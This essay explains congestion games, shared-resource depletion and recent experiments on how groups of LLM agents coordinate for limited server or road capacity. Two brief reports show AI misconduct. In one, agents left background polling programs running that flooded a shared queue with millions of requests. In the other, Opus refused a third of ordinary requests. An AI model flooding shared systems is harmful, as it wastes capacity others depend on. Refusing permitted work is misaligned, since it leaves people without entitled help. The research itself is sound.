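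The minority game simplifies the problem further. *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang) describes a game in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and everyone on the less popular side gets a point. With 101 players, at most 50 can win. If everyone flips a coin, an average of 46.5 win. If everyone reasons the same way and picks the same side, nobody wins. Kets (2007) writes in *The minority game* that players have to "coordinate to differentiate". Any division of the players into groups of 50 and 51 is an equilibrium, but there are a vast number of ways to divide them, and none is the obvious choice.

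Players whose strategies are too similar can do worse than if they flipped coins. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo gave each player two random strategies, and the player followed the one with the better record. Each strategy picked a side based on which sides had won in recent rounds. When strategies looked back only a few rounds, there were few different ones to draw from, and too many players tended to choose the same side. Suppose side 1 wins after a certain run of results. The next time that run occurs, everyone with at least one strategy that picks side 1, about three quarters of the players, will use it, and side 1 will lose badly. With 101 players and a memory of six rounds, the strategies were varied enough to beat coin flips. With much longer memories, the results drifted back towards the coin-flip level.

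Copying the best player can remove that variety. Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. Exact copies led to "tremendous waste", but the group improved over time when a copy could differ from the original in one strategy.

Identical agents can share a regrowing stock much more easily than a fixed number of server slots. When the energy reserve of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is half full, its four agents can all follow the same rule and each draw about 2.3 kWh a day without shrinking it. Ten identical agents with four server slots have no such rule unless they randomize, because they would all submit jobs or all hold back. If each submits with probability 0.4, they fill an average of 3.4 slots. They can also take turns, but they then need something to tell them apart, such as a number. The difficulty arises because slots can't be divided. If the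 ten agents shared bandwidth instead, each could take a tenth.

### What happens to excess requests

The loss from crowding also depends on the rationing rule. Suppose ten new agents arrive each hour with one job each, and a shared server can finish four jobs an hour. A job is worth 1 if it runs on the server immediately and 0.3 if the agent runs it on its own slow machine instead. A planner would send four jobs to the server and six to slow machines, for a total value of 5.8 an hour.

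| Rationing rule | What selfish agents do | Total value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, losers get nothing | All ten submit | 4.0 |
| Proportional cuts, partial work has value | All ten submit | 4.0 |
| Delay in a queue | Agents join until the wait removes the advantage | 3.0 |
| Crash above four jobs, agents coordinate | Exactly four submit | 5.8 |
| Crash above four jobs, agents randomise alike | Each submits with probability 0.48 | 3.0 |

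In the lottery, an agent that submits has at least a 40 percent chance of getting 1, which beats a guaranteed 0.3, so all ten submit and six jobs are lost. Rejecting those six early enough for them to run on the agents' own machines removes the dilemma, because the total is then 5.8 even though everyone submits.

Proportional cuts give each agent 0.4 of a slot for certain, which is worth the same on average if partial work has value. They also reward exaggeration, because an agent that asks for two slots while the others ask for one gets 0.73 of a slot. If everyone doubles their request, each gets 0.4 again, and the requests no longer show who needs what.

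The queue finishes every job, yet it produces less value than the lottery. If a job loses 0.1 of its value for each hour it waits, agents keep joining until the wait is about seven hours. A job in the queue is then worth 0.3, the same as on a slow machine, so the server adds nothing. The server is still busy all the time, so an evaluation that measured only the number of finished jobs would not detect the loss. A short test would not detect it either, because the backlog takes about five hours to build up and the agents do well until then.

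Under the crash rule, a fifth job destroys the work of the other four, so no agent wants to submit the fifth. Any outcome in which exactly four agents submit is an equilibrium and achieves the planner's total, but there are 210 such groups of four and the agents have no obvious way to choose one. If they all randomise in the same way, they average only 0.3 each, and if all ten submit, they get nothing. Hard limits in larger networks have a similar effect. *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* (2014) reports Correa and colleagues' result that the price of anarchy is unbounded under capacity limits, although the best equilibrium can be as efficient as it is without them.

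Whether crowding wastes capacity also depends on how winners are rewarded. In the basic minority game, every winner gets a point, so a lopsided split between the two sides wastes points because fewer players win. *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs* considers winners who divide a fixed amount, like a few baboons that find a fruit tree in a quiet part of the forest. The total is then the same whether two or fifty share it, so a lopsided split is unequal but not wasteful.

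### Why more information can make crowding worse

In the two-step example, the converter could already have existed without any agent knowing about it. If a fraction s of the agents learns about it, their jobs take 1 + s hours, while everyone else's take 1.5 + s/2. When a fifth of the agents know, their jobs take 1.2 hours and the others take 1.6. Each uninformed agent would still finish sooner by learning about it. But once more than half know, even the informed agents' jobs take longer than the 1.5 hours they took when no one knew.

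In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) worked out which networks can leave an agent worse off after it learns about more routes. This can't happen if the network is a chain of parts and every route through a part has at least one link that no other route uses. Separate servers side by side meet this condition, so an agent that learns about another server won't end up worse off in equilibrium, though it may crowd the agents already there. Few real road networks meet the condition, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that route-guidance apps may make traffic worse.

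Even with separate servers, fresh information can cause crowding before agents reach an equilibrium. If ten agents all receive the same up-to-date report that server B is empty, they may all go there at once, whereas their choices may spread out if they check the load at different times. Kets cites experiments in which people who could see what others had done sometimes earned less on average. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) found that LLM agents chose routes more steadily when they had less information about others' choices.

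Old reports cause a different problem, because agents keep correcting an imbalance that has already gone. Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, modelled two queues whose reported lengths are out of date by a fixed delay Δ. In total, λ customers arrive per hour and tend to join the queue that looks shorter. Each customer takes 1/μ hours to serve on average. When the queues are nearly equal, the difference between them, D, changes at the rate

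dD/dt = −(λ/2) × D(t − Δ) − μ × D(t)

The first term is the customers' response to the old difference. If the delay is short, the response shrinks the current difference. If it is long, customers keep joining the queue that used to be shorter until it is the longer one, and the queues swing back and forth indefinitely. This starts when the delay exceeds

Δ = 2 arccos(−2μ/λ) / √(λ² − 4μ²)

With ten arrivals an hour and an average service time of one hour, the limit is 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. With 100 arrivals an hour, it is less than two minutes. Pender and colleagues show a hospital website that reported its emergency-room wait 20 minutes late. A report that combines a queue's length with how fast it is changing, as in *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019), can raise the limit. The paper proves that there is a best weight for the rate of change.

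Agents can also avoid the swings by using less of the information. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher studied jobs that choose a server from a load report that updates only at intervals. Suppose there are ten servers that each finish about one job a second, nine new jobs arrive every second, and the report updates every ten seconds. If every job goes to the server that looks least busy, that server receives 90 jobs before the next update and finishes about ten. If each job instead picks two servers at random and goes to the one that looks less busy, the same server receives about 18. Mitzenmacher found that this rule works very well over a wide range of conditions, whereas always choosing the server that looks least busy can perform extremely badly.

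## How do AI agents behave when capacity is limited each round?

Groups that share limited capacity can fail through overload (agents send a resource more requests than it can serve), idle capacity (places stay empty while an agent still wants one) or unfair access (some agents regularly get less than others). These failures can occur separately or together. When ten agents compete for four slots on a server, they overload it but leave no slot idle. If the same four agents win every hour, access is unfair even though the server finishes as many jobs as it can. A group can also overload one server while another stands idle.

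### A flooded queue

Anthropic saw extreme overload when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate ran background programs that polled the system about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

At that speed, one program would send 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours, and two dozen programs could do it in an hour. Each agent therefore had to make only one bad decision, which was to start a program and leave it running. The incentive to ask often resembles the incentive to exaggerate under proportional cuts, because an agent that asks more often than the others is more likely to be asking just as a place opens. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so we can tell that the overload was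 severe but not how much work the polling prevented.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, study a smaller version of this problem, which they call competitive resource overreach. Five agents share 20 teraflops of computing power per round for five rounds, and each requests between 2 and 8. The resource is congestible because the full 20 teraflops are available again each round, regardless of earlier use. If every agent requested 4, the total would equal the supply, and if every agent requested 8, it would be twice the supply. Huang and colleagues group overreach with failures in which agents' local choices together cause problems for the whole system, such as congestion.

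### Noticing that a server has recovered

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds in which to finish it. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could finish six jobs in each of the last two. Server B could finish two jobs in every round. If a server received more jobs than it could finish, a lottery decided which ones it ran, and the agents whose jobs weren't picked could try again in the next round. Each agent was instructed to complete its own job, and the agents couldn't message each other.

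All the agents read the same status report, which was two rounds old. It listed A as working while A was down and as down after A recovered. A planner who knew the true capacities could have finished all 16 jobs, so every missed deadline was avoidable.

The agents first had to discover that A was working again. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 61 percent of deadlines when given a compact version of the report and a count of the previous round's requests. When Ezaki and colleagues added 69 words explaining that A might start out unavailable, could recover once, and would then stay up, missed deadlines fell to 7 percent. A reminder of similar length, which just repeated rules the agents already had, lowered them only to 52 percent. Neither text revealed when A would recover.

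In this set-up, agents might try A again because they had failed there earlier. To rule that out, the researchers used code to send every job to B for two rounds and let the 12 remaining agents choose freely in the third. Without the explanation, Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions. With it, their choices depended heavily on how the report presented the capacities. About 1 percent of agents tried A after reading the compact report. An expanded report gave the same capacities but dated each server's figure separately and labelled the figures as delayed. After reading it, 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of Haiku agents tried A.

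Haiku's agents were nearly unanimous in favoring A, and this already reduced the number of jobs they finished. In 11 of their 12 groups nobody used B, and the groups finished an average of 6.1 jobs out of a possible 8. Luna's agents favored A less strongly, used both servers, and finished an average of 7.5.

### Acting on one agent's success

A discovery helps the group only if other agents act on it. To test this, Ezaki and colleagues used code to control the first three rounds and send one agent to A, where its job succeeded. They then ran the final round, with nine jobs left, from that same starting point with and without a shared record of the success.

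Among agents that had also read the explanation of recovery, the record raised the share choosing A, the recovered server, by 69 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. Missed deadlines fell from 34 to 14 percent for Luna and from 30 to 19 percent for Haiku. Haiku agents that had only the reminder of the rules never chose A without the record, but always chose it once they learned of one success there.

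The record was valuable because the status report was so old. When the researchers shortened the delay to one round, by the final round the report itself listed A as working, and the record changed far fewer choices.

Agents can also learn of a success from ordinary traffic figures. In one comparison, Haiku groups that could see how many requests each server had received and accepted in the previous round missed 20 percent of deadlines, while groups without those figures missed 74 percent. But the same figures can lead agents to all choose the same server at once. In a version where both servers worked throughout, all 16 Luna agents with the figures went to A, the ten that lost the lottery all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. They needed four rounds for work the two servers could have done in two. Agents without the figures mostly kept trying A and finished sooner.

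### Nine jobs and eight places

In the final round, if m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The group completes eight jobs if it sends seven to A and two to B, or six to A and three to B. If it sends all nine to A, A completes six and rejects three while B receives none, so the group has both overload and idle capacity in the same round.

All nine agents choosing A is a failure to coordinate rather than a result of selfishness, since a better split could benefit everyone without a sacrifice from anyone. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. An agent that cared only about its own job would therefore choose B if it foresaw the crowd, so all nine choosing A is not an equilibrium.

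However, identical agents cannot reliably complete eight jobs. All nine had the same prompt and couldn't see one another's choices, so the best they could do was randomise with the same probabilities. If each chose A with 74 percent probability, they would split perfectly a little more than half the time and complete 7.40 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues ran this round with five models and 24 groups per condition. The table shows the average number of jobs completed out of eight. For the results in the last column, each agent also received its own random number between 0 and 1, with no instruction on how to use it.

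| Model | No record of the success | Record shared | Record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | about 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | about 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the record, four of the models sent all or nearly all of their jobs to A. Sol and Opus did this even though both reasoned at a medium setting. Gemini's agents made the opposite mistake, sending 147 of 216 requests to B, which had room for only two jobs per group, and leaving places at A empty.

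The benefit of sharing varied more than the crowding did. Sol gained a lot, but Luna and Haiku gained almost nothing, although both had gained in the earlier test with the same kind of record. This time, about half of the Luna and Haiku agents chose A even without the record. The prompts had not changed, so how often a model makes a given choice can differ between batches of runs.

Crowding also costs nothing when the chosen server has time to serve everyone. Suppose n jobs remain, the servers can finish a and b jobs a round, and h rounds are left. If every agent always chooses A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

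min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

With nine jobs and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. The loss is zero with six jobs, because A can take them all, and also with nine jobs and two rounds. Haiku's agents chose A in every such test, and their losses matched the formula exactly. An evaluation that counted unanimity itself as a failure would therefore wrongly flag cases with no loss.

In the opposite case, where A recovered to only three places, sharing the record drew more of Luna's agents there and cut the jobs they completed from 4.71 to 3.75.

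### Different numbers and common numbers

Agents with private numbers might do better because their inputs differ, or because a number in the prompt improves their reasoning. To separate these explanations, Ezaki and colleagues gave each of 24 random numbers to nine agents. In one arrangement, the nine agents with the same number formed a group. In the other, every member of a group had a different number. The two arrangements used the same prompts and differed only in which agents shared the servers.

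Sol's groups completed 6.00 jobs with no number, 5.12 with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers. Gemini's groups completed 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25 jobs, in the same order. Sol sent almost the same total to A in both arrangements (160 and 158 of 216 requests), so the improvement came entirely from how requests were distributed within groups.

Another test with Sol suggests how this works. Its agents never chose B when their private number was below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was 0.7 or higher. They roughly followed a cut-off rule without being told to. Under such a rule, agents with different numbers spread out between A and B, while agents with a common number tend to make the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups with a common number, every agent chose A and six jobs succeeded. In the other seven, most agents chose B and only two to four jobs succeeded.

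When the numbers differed, 73 percent of Sol's requests went to A, close to the ideal of 74 percent. That may be a coincidence, because the researchers did not test whether the cut-off would move if the servers' capacities changed. The method also does not work for every model. Haiku ignored the numbers, Luna sent only 4 of 216 requests to B, and Opus refused a third of its requests when a number was present.

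Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not help overall either. However, Sol and Haiku exactly followed an explicit rule that sent agents who drew numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A. They completed an average of 7.46 jobs and fell short of eight only because the draws sometimes sent too many or too few agents to B.

### Why copies crowd together

Copies of a model differ only in what they read and the software around them. Anthropic found that when these match, the copies often behave alike even when they have a huge range of choices. In one test, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. In another, researchers asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program.

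Copies of a model share the same probability of making each choice, but their actual choices can differ because a model's answers involve some randomness. Nine copies choosing between two servers use them fairly well if each picks server A with probability 0.74, but not if that probability is 0.99. The risk comes from situations that push the shared probability close to 0 or 1, because nearly all the copies then choose the same server.

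A small change in how software describes a situation can make copies of an AI agent act alike. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle, where each repeatedly read the others' positions and moved forward, moved back or stayed. When given a short numerical summary of the positions, agents running on a GPT model bunched together in all 12 runs in which their moves drew them along the circle. They never did when given a histogram instead. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern when each move carried them further. The agents had no goal and no scarce resource, so the experiment doesn't show whether acting alike would hurt them.

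When road capacity is limited, agents that make the same choice slow each other down. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose daily between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, they averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and switch, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

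About 96 percent of the agents stayed on the same road day after day, and most of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or causing crowds. Each agent seemed to expect the rest to leave, and as in Arthur's bar model, the shared prediction was false because everyone acted on it. At a split of 47 to 3, any one of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Although the agents saw their own slow times every day, none of the ten groups had broken this pattern after 100 rounds.

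How badly a group gets stuck depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it reasoned before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck even with the tip alone. Every prompt also asked the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

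Giving the warning to only some agents could help. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when all the agents received yesterday's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the warning. When five received the warning and the others received the travel times, the average was 65 minutes. The warned agents avoided the emptier road, which offset the others' tendency to crowd onto it.

Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes both with the travel times and with the warning, the same as if they had chosen roads by flipping coins. But individual choices were far from random, since some people regularly followed the reports and others regularly avoided the recommended road. These consistent differences probably helped keep the roads balanced.

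### A human routing experiment with language models

Goodyear and colleagues repeated a 2009 experiment on Braess's network with 18 GPT-4o agents in place of the 18 human players. GPT-4o is a much older model than those in the two-server study. The agents chose routes for 40 rounds. The first network had two routes, and each agent lost 210 points plus 10 for every agent on its route. In equilibrium, nine agents use each route and everyone loses 300. The second network added Braess's free link between the routes, and in equilibrium all 18 agents cross it and lose 360 each. The average loss would be lowest, at about 298, if only two to four agents crossed.

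The researchers varied how they described earlier rounds to the agents. Each agent read either the full transcript or a summary, learned either its payoffs or its regret (how much more the best route would have earned it), and saw either only its own choices or everyone's. Combining these options gave eight formats.

In the first network, every format averaged close to nine agents on each route over 40 rounds, as would be expected in equilibrium. But with full transcripts, the quieter route had only about 15 percent of the agents in a typical round, compared with about 40 percent with summaries and 50 percent in equilibrium. The averages were still nearly even because the crowd moved back and forth between the routes.

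In the second network, the average number of agents on the bridge ranged from 4.7 to 17.7. The highest number came from agents that read summaries, were told their regret and saw only their own choices. The lowest came from agents with the opposite of all three. The human players averaged 14.8, so the agents could be closer to equilibrium than people or much further from it, depending only on how the same history was presented to them.

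Goodyear and colleagues wanted formats that reproduce equilibrium, and summaries and regret did this best. But equilibrium in the second network is a bad outcome for everyone, and agents with summaries generally earned less there than agents with full transcripts. A study of cooperation also needs to compare agents with the planner benchmark, or it will reward them for reaching a bad equilibrium.

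### Learners that cycle

Some agents learn about crowding by trial and error alone. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate of how good each route is and moves it towards the latest result after each trip. The learning rate α sets how far:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate)

Carissimo and colleagues ran 100 such agents on Braess's network for 100,000 rounds. The agents usually chose the route with the best estimate but tried a random one 1 percent of the time. Each agent updated only the route it had just used, so its estimates of the others went out of date. When nearly all the agents took the route over the bridge, it became slow, and their old estimates made the other routes look better. Many agents switched at about the same time, and the average journey dropped from the equilibrium's 2 hours towards the planner's 1.5. Agents then gradually rediscovered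 the bridge, and journeys lengthened again.

Over a whole run, groups that cycled quickly did better than they would have at equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues call this tacit collusion, because the agents improve on the competitive outcome without any agreement. Unlike collusion between sellers, which harms their customers, this can benefit every traveller. When agents also learned quickly how the routes they had not taken were doing, the cycles faded, the average journey grew longer and the advantage disappeared.

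The advantage also depended on the agents being alike. Groups did best with a learning rate of about 0.6, but if every other agent used 0.6, a designer could shorten one agent's journeys by setting its rate to about 0.01. If the others used a low rate, a high one was better. For every shared rate that Carissimo and colleagues tried, a single agent gained by using a different one. Identical learners in a test may therefore cooperate better than the same kind of learners would once separate companies tune their own.

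### Who bears the delay

Differences in learning rate can also make delays fall unfairly on one group. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) placed two groups of 100 Q-learners at different starting points on a network like Braess's. When both groups learned at the same rate, neither had consistently longer journeys. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other and a new link opened, the slower learners had longer journeys. Total travel time was about the same as with equal learning rates, so measuring efficiency alone would not have revealed the difference.

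In a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro studied by Michailidis and colleagues, selfish travellers in equilibrium do as well as a planner could arrange. On the current network, agents with different learning rates eventually reached that result, though it could take thousands of rounds. When a hypothetical new line was added, agents with some combinations of learning rates never reached it.

People can benefit in the same way when agents all make the same mistake. In the route-warning experiment, Ezaki and colleagues also mixed people and copies of GPT-5.4 mini in groups of 20. The table shows their average journey times in minutes, with the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

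| Agents among 20 drivers | People | Agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people learned to take it. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people on that road rose from 62 percent in the first few rounds to 95 percent in the last ten. This adjustment made the whole group much faster than a group of 20 agents, and the people received most of the benefit. Groups with ten agents did as well on average as all-human groups, but the agents' journeys took about nine minutes longer than the people's. Clients who had delegated the choice of road to these agents would therefore have had longer journeys than the people who chose for themselves.

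Access can be unfair even when a group wastes nothing. Huang and colleagues had three agents share a graphics processor that was cheap for 20 hours and then became too expensive for them. The cheap hours were not renewed, so the resource was finite rather than congestible, but the agents again competed for places in a queue. Each agent had a ten-hour job with two stages. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

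When this favour was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other, and both finished their jobs. The second agent did not finish its own. The group used every cheap hour and finished two jobs, the most that 20 hours allowed. Over six trials the first agent used the favour four times and never for the second agent, which is a consistent pattern but a small sample. Huang and colleagues then charged $80 for each favour. The alliance weakened, but the first agent still finished its job, while the third completed only the first stage of its own. The fee made monopoly less common, but the cheap hours produced one finished job instead of two.

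## When does it pay to run down a resource that regrows or wears out?

A crowded server is fully usable again in the next round, so agents that overload it lose only that round's work. With a resource that regrows, whatever the agents leave behind also produces part of the next round's supply. When an agent takes a unit now, the group therefore loses both that unit and the supply it would have produced. This second loss can be close to zero or can outweigh everything else, depending mostly on how full the resource is and how much the agents value later rounds.

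### The largest steady take

Under the logistic rule, a stock S regrows by rS(1 − S/K) each round, where K is its capacity and r is its speed of renewal. The slope of this expression is r(1 − 2S/K), which is positive below half capacity and negative above it. Regrowth therefore peaks at S = K/2, where it equals

r × (K/2) × (1/2) = rK/4

This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount that agents can take every round without shrinking the stock.

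Suppose K is 100 and r is 0.4, so the maximum sustainable yield is 10 units per round, and the stock starts at 50. In each round the stock regrows, and then four agents take 3 units each, or 12 in total. The table compares them with a group that takes 10 in total each round.

| After round | Stock, taking 12 | Total taken at 12 a round | Total taken at 10 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.5 | 60 | 50 |
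| 10 | 24.1 | 120 | 100 |
| 13 | 6.4 | 156 | 130 |
| 14 | 0 | 165 | 140 |
| 17 | 0 | 165 | 170 |
| 30 | 0 | 165 | 300 |

After five rounds the first group has taken 10 units more than the steady group and still has most of its stock. Its stock then shrinks faster, because a smaller stock regrows less. In round 14 its agents find only 8.8 units and take them all. The steady group's total overtakes the first group's in round 17, with 50 units still in stock. A ten-round test that counted only the total taken would have wrongly ranked the first group higher.

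Early overuse is quick to correct. If the first group stops for one round after round 5, the stock returns to 49. After round 10, the group has to rest for three rounds to bring the stock back to that level, and after round 13 it has to rest for eight to bring it back above 50.

Taking exactly the maximum leaves no margin for accidents. If an accident cuts the stock from 50 to 45, regrowth falls to 9.9, and a group that keeps taking 10 a round will eventually empty it. If the group takes 9 a round instead, the stock settles at about 66 and recovers from any accident that leaves more than about 34.

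Even a planner may run a stock down below half capacity. One extra unit left in the stock becomes 1 + r(1 − 2S/K) units by the next round. A planner who values every unit equally leaves just enough for this growth to offset the discount factor d:

1 + r(1 − 2S/K) = 1/d

With d at 0.9, the planner in the example reduces the stock to 36 and then takes 9.2 a round. If d is below about 0.71, the stock never grows fast enough to be worth keeping, and the planner takes everything at once. A shrinking stock therefore does not by itself show that agents have failed to cooperate.

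### Why open access wastes the surplus

The discussion so far has assumed that agents can take units at no cost. The economist H. Scott Gordon included costs in his 1954 analysis. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain, he concluded that competition under open access eliminates the surplus that users could have kept by coordinating.

Suppose the example stock is a fishery. Each boat catches 1 percent of the stock per round, and running it for a round costs as much as 0.2 units of fish are worth. When the stock is 50, a boat catches 0.5 units and makes a profit worth 0.3 units, so more boats join until the stock falls to 20, where each boat catches 0.2 units and only breaks even. The stock then regrows by 6.4 units a round, and 32 boats catch all of that regrowth at a total cost equal to its value.

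A planner who valued all rounds equally would run 16 boats and hold the stock at 60. Those boats would catch 9.6 units at a cost of 3.2, leaving a surplus of 6.4. Under open access, twice as many boats catch a third less fish.

The fishery survives because fish become too expensive to catch. If boats cost half as much to run, they would keep joining until the stock fell to 10. This protection may be much weaker when the users are software agents, since another request often costs an agent almost nothing.

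The fishers in Gordon's model also ignore the future. This makes sense when anyone can join, because a newcomer may take whatever an existing user leaves. Users in a small, fixed group have more reason to hold back.

### Why self-interest need not empty the stock

David Levhari and Leonard Mirman modelled such a group in 1980. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, set out their model and compare different assumptions about what the users know. Two users share a stock, each values a take of x at ln x, and whatever they leave grows by the rule

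S(t+1) = (S(t) − X(t))^α

where α is between 0 and 1. The stock is measured as a fraction of the level it would reach if nobody used it. With α at 0.5, for example, a remainder of 0.25 grows to 0.5.

If α is 1, nothing grows and the model becomes the fixed-stock race. For smaller α, the same solution holds with αd in place of d. The table extends the model to larger groups, with α at 0.5 and d at 0.9. It shows the levels at which the stock and the total take settle, as percentages of the unused stock.

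| Users | Stock | Total take per round |
|---|---|---|
| One user, or a planner for any number | 45 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 29 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 17 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.0 |

Two selfish users overuse the stock but still get 83 percent of the planner's steady take, while ten users get only 28 percent. Less patient users also do worse. When the discount factor d is 0.5, two users hold the stock at 14 percent, while a planner with the same discount factor would hold it at 25 percent.

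The stock never disappears in this model because a small remainder grows extremely fast. A remainder of 0.04, for example, grows fivefold to 0.2 in one round. Under the logistic rule with r at 0.4, by contrast, a stock can't grow by more than 40 percent in a round, so agents that together take more than 40 percent of the starting stock every round will drive it towards zero.

Other equilibria are possible too. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied games of this type in which users respond only to the current stock. They found that users always end up with less than they could have had, but that this can happen because they use too little. For instance, each user could hold back if they expect the others to grab much more once the stock falls below some level. According to *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, there are infinitely many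 equilibria if the resource is productive enough, and some keep the stock close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before overuse begins. But with enough users, taking as much as possible is also an equilibrium.

Fast regrowth can remove the dilemma. In the model from *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, users preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough and deplete it if it doesn't. When the researchers tested this with people, groups needed both fast regrowth and enough members willing to follow a rule that required personal sacrifice.

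### What agents must see to hold back

The two users in the Levhari–Mirman model lose out because each responds to the other's restraint by taking more. If one leaves an extra unit, the other takes part of it, so the user who saves gets only part of the benefit.

Amir and Nannerup show that the problem disappears if both users commit at the start to a complete schedule of how much they will take. Each then knows that the other won't take what it saves, and the resulting equilibrium matches the planner's path. More information can therefore make things worse, since users do best when they can't react to the stock and worst when they react only to its current level. If they also remember the past, they can do better than when they react only to the current level, and may match the planner.

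The result depends on users committing permanently to a schedule and affecting each other only through the stock. It would not carry over to fishers who also lower each other's prices by selling in the same market. Amir and Nannerup note that economists now generally consider such commitment unrealistic.

Memory helps because it lets users threaten to race forever if anyone takes too much, as they could with a fixed stock. Jonathan Cave analysed such agreements in 1987. In the example with α at 0.5, this threat can keep two users on the planner's path if their discount factor is at least about 0.55, while ten users need a discount factor of at least about 0.62. More users make cheating more tempting, but they also make the race much worse, so the required patience rises only slightly.

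In Cave's model, users remember past takes as well as past stocks. If regrowth were predictable, the stock level alone would reveal cheating, but real regrowth varies. Suppose four agents have agreed to take 2.5 units each from a stock that regrows by 8 to 12 units a round. If one takes 4, the stock ends up 1.5 units lower than it should be, which low regrowth could easily explain. Without a record of who took what, the others must either let some cheating pass or sometimes punish the group when nobody cheated.

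Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, examined how well users can cooperate without such a record. They designed the harshest punishment that users would still be willing to carry out, because a harsher threat supports cooperation under more conditions. Whether the threat sustains cooperation depends on the number of users, the discount rate, the price of the harvest and how fast the resource regrows.

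### Worn capacity and points of no return

Leaving a resource unused for a while lets a depleted stock regrow, but it may not restore capacity lost to wear. Suppose wear lowers K in the first example from 100 to 80. The maximum sustainable yield then falls from 10 to 8. Taking 10 per round from a stock of 50 was sustainable before the wear, but now it empties the stock in round 17.

Some resources also have a tipping point, a level beyond which the damage continues by itself. Suppose the fish in the example can't reproduce once fewer than 20 units remain. The group that takes 12 units a round pushes the stock below this level in round 11. It still catches its full 12 units in round 12, although by then even a ban on fishing would not save the stock. In round 13 it finds only about 7 units left.

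*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) gives several examples of dangerous thresholds. Enough space debris could make an orbit unusable, and enough antibiotic use could make a disease resistant. Many fish species have a critical minimum population, but nobody knows what it is. Catches can also stay high while a population shrinks towards a crash, because some species gather in groups and fishing equipment improves.

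### How a known threshold can help

A threshold gives agents more to lose, but it can also make cooperation easier. In most social dilemmas, one agent's extra use does a little damage that the whole group shares. Just before a known threshold, the same extra use may cause the entire loss, including the agent's own share. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if avoiding the threshold is valuable enough, the danger is enough to enforce an agreement to stay clear of it.

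Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Players paid to prevent a catastrophe, which creates the same kind of choice as limiting their use of a resource. Each could buy up to 10 cheap chips at €0.10 apiece and up to 10 expensive ones at €1 apiece. Each chip bought gave every group member €0.05. In the basic version, every player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips.

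If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth should do the same. That costs €6, but a tenth player who buys none loses €15 in damage and €0.75 in payments. If the others buy nothing, the tenth can't reach 150 alone and should also buy nothing. The game therefore has two equilibria. Each player gains €1.50 in the first and loses €15 in the second, so the players only need to trust one another to choose the first.

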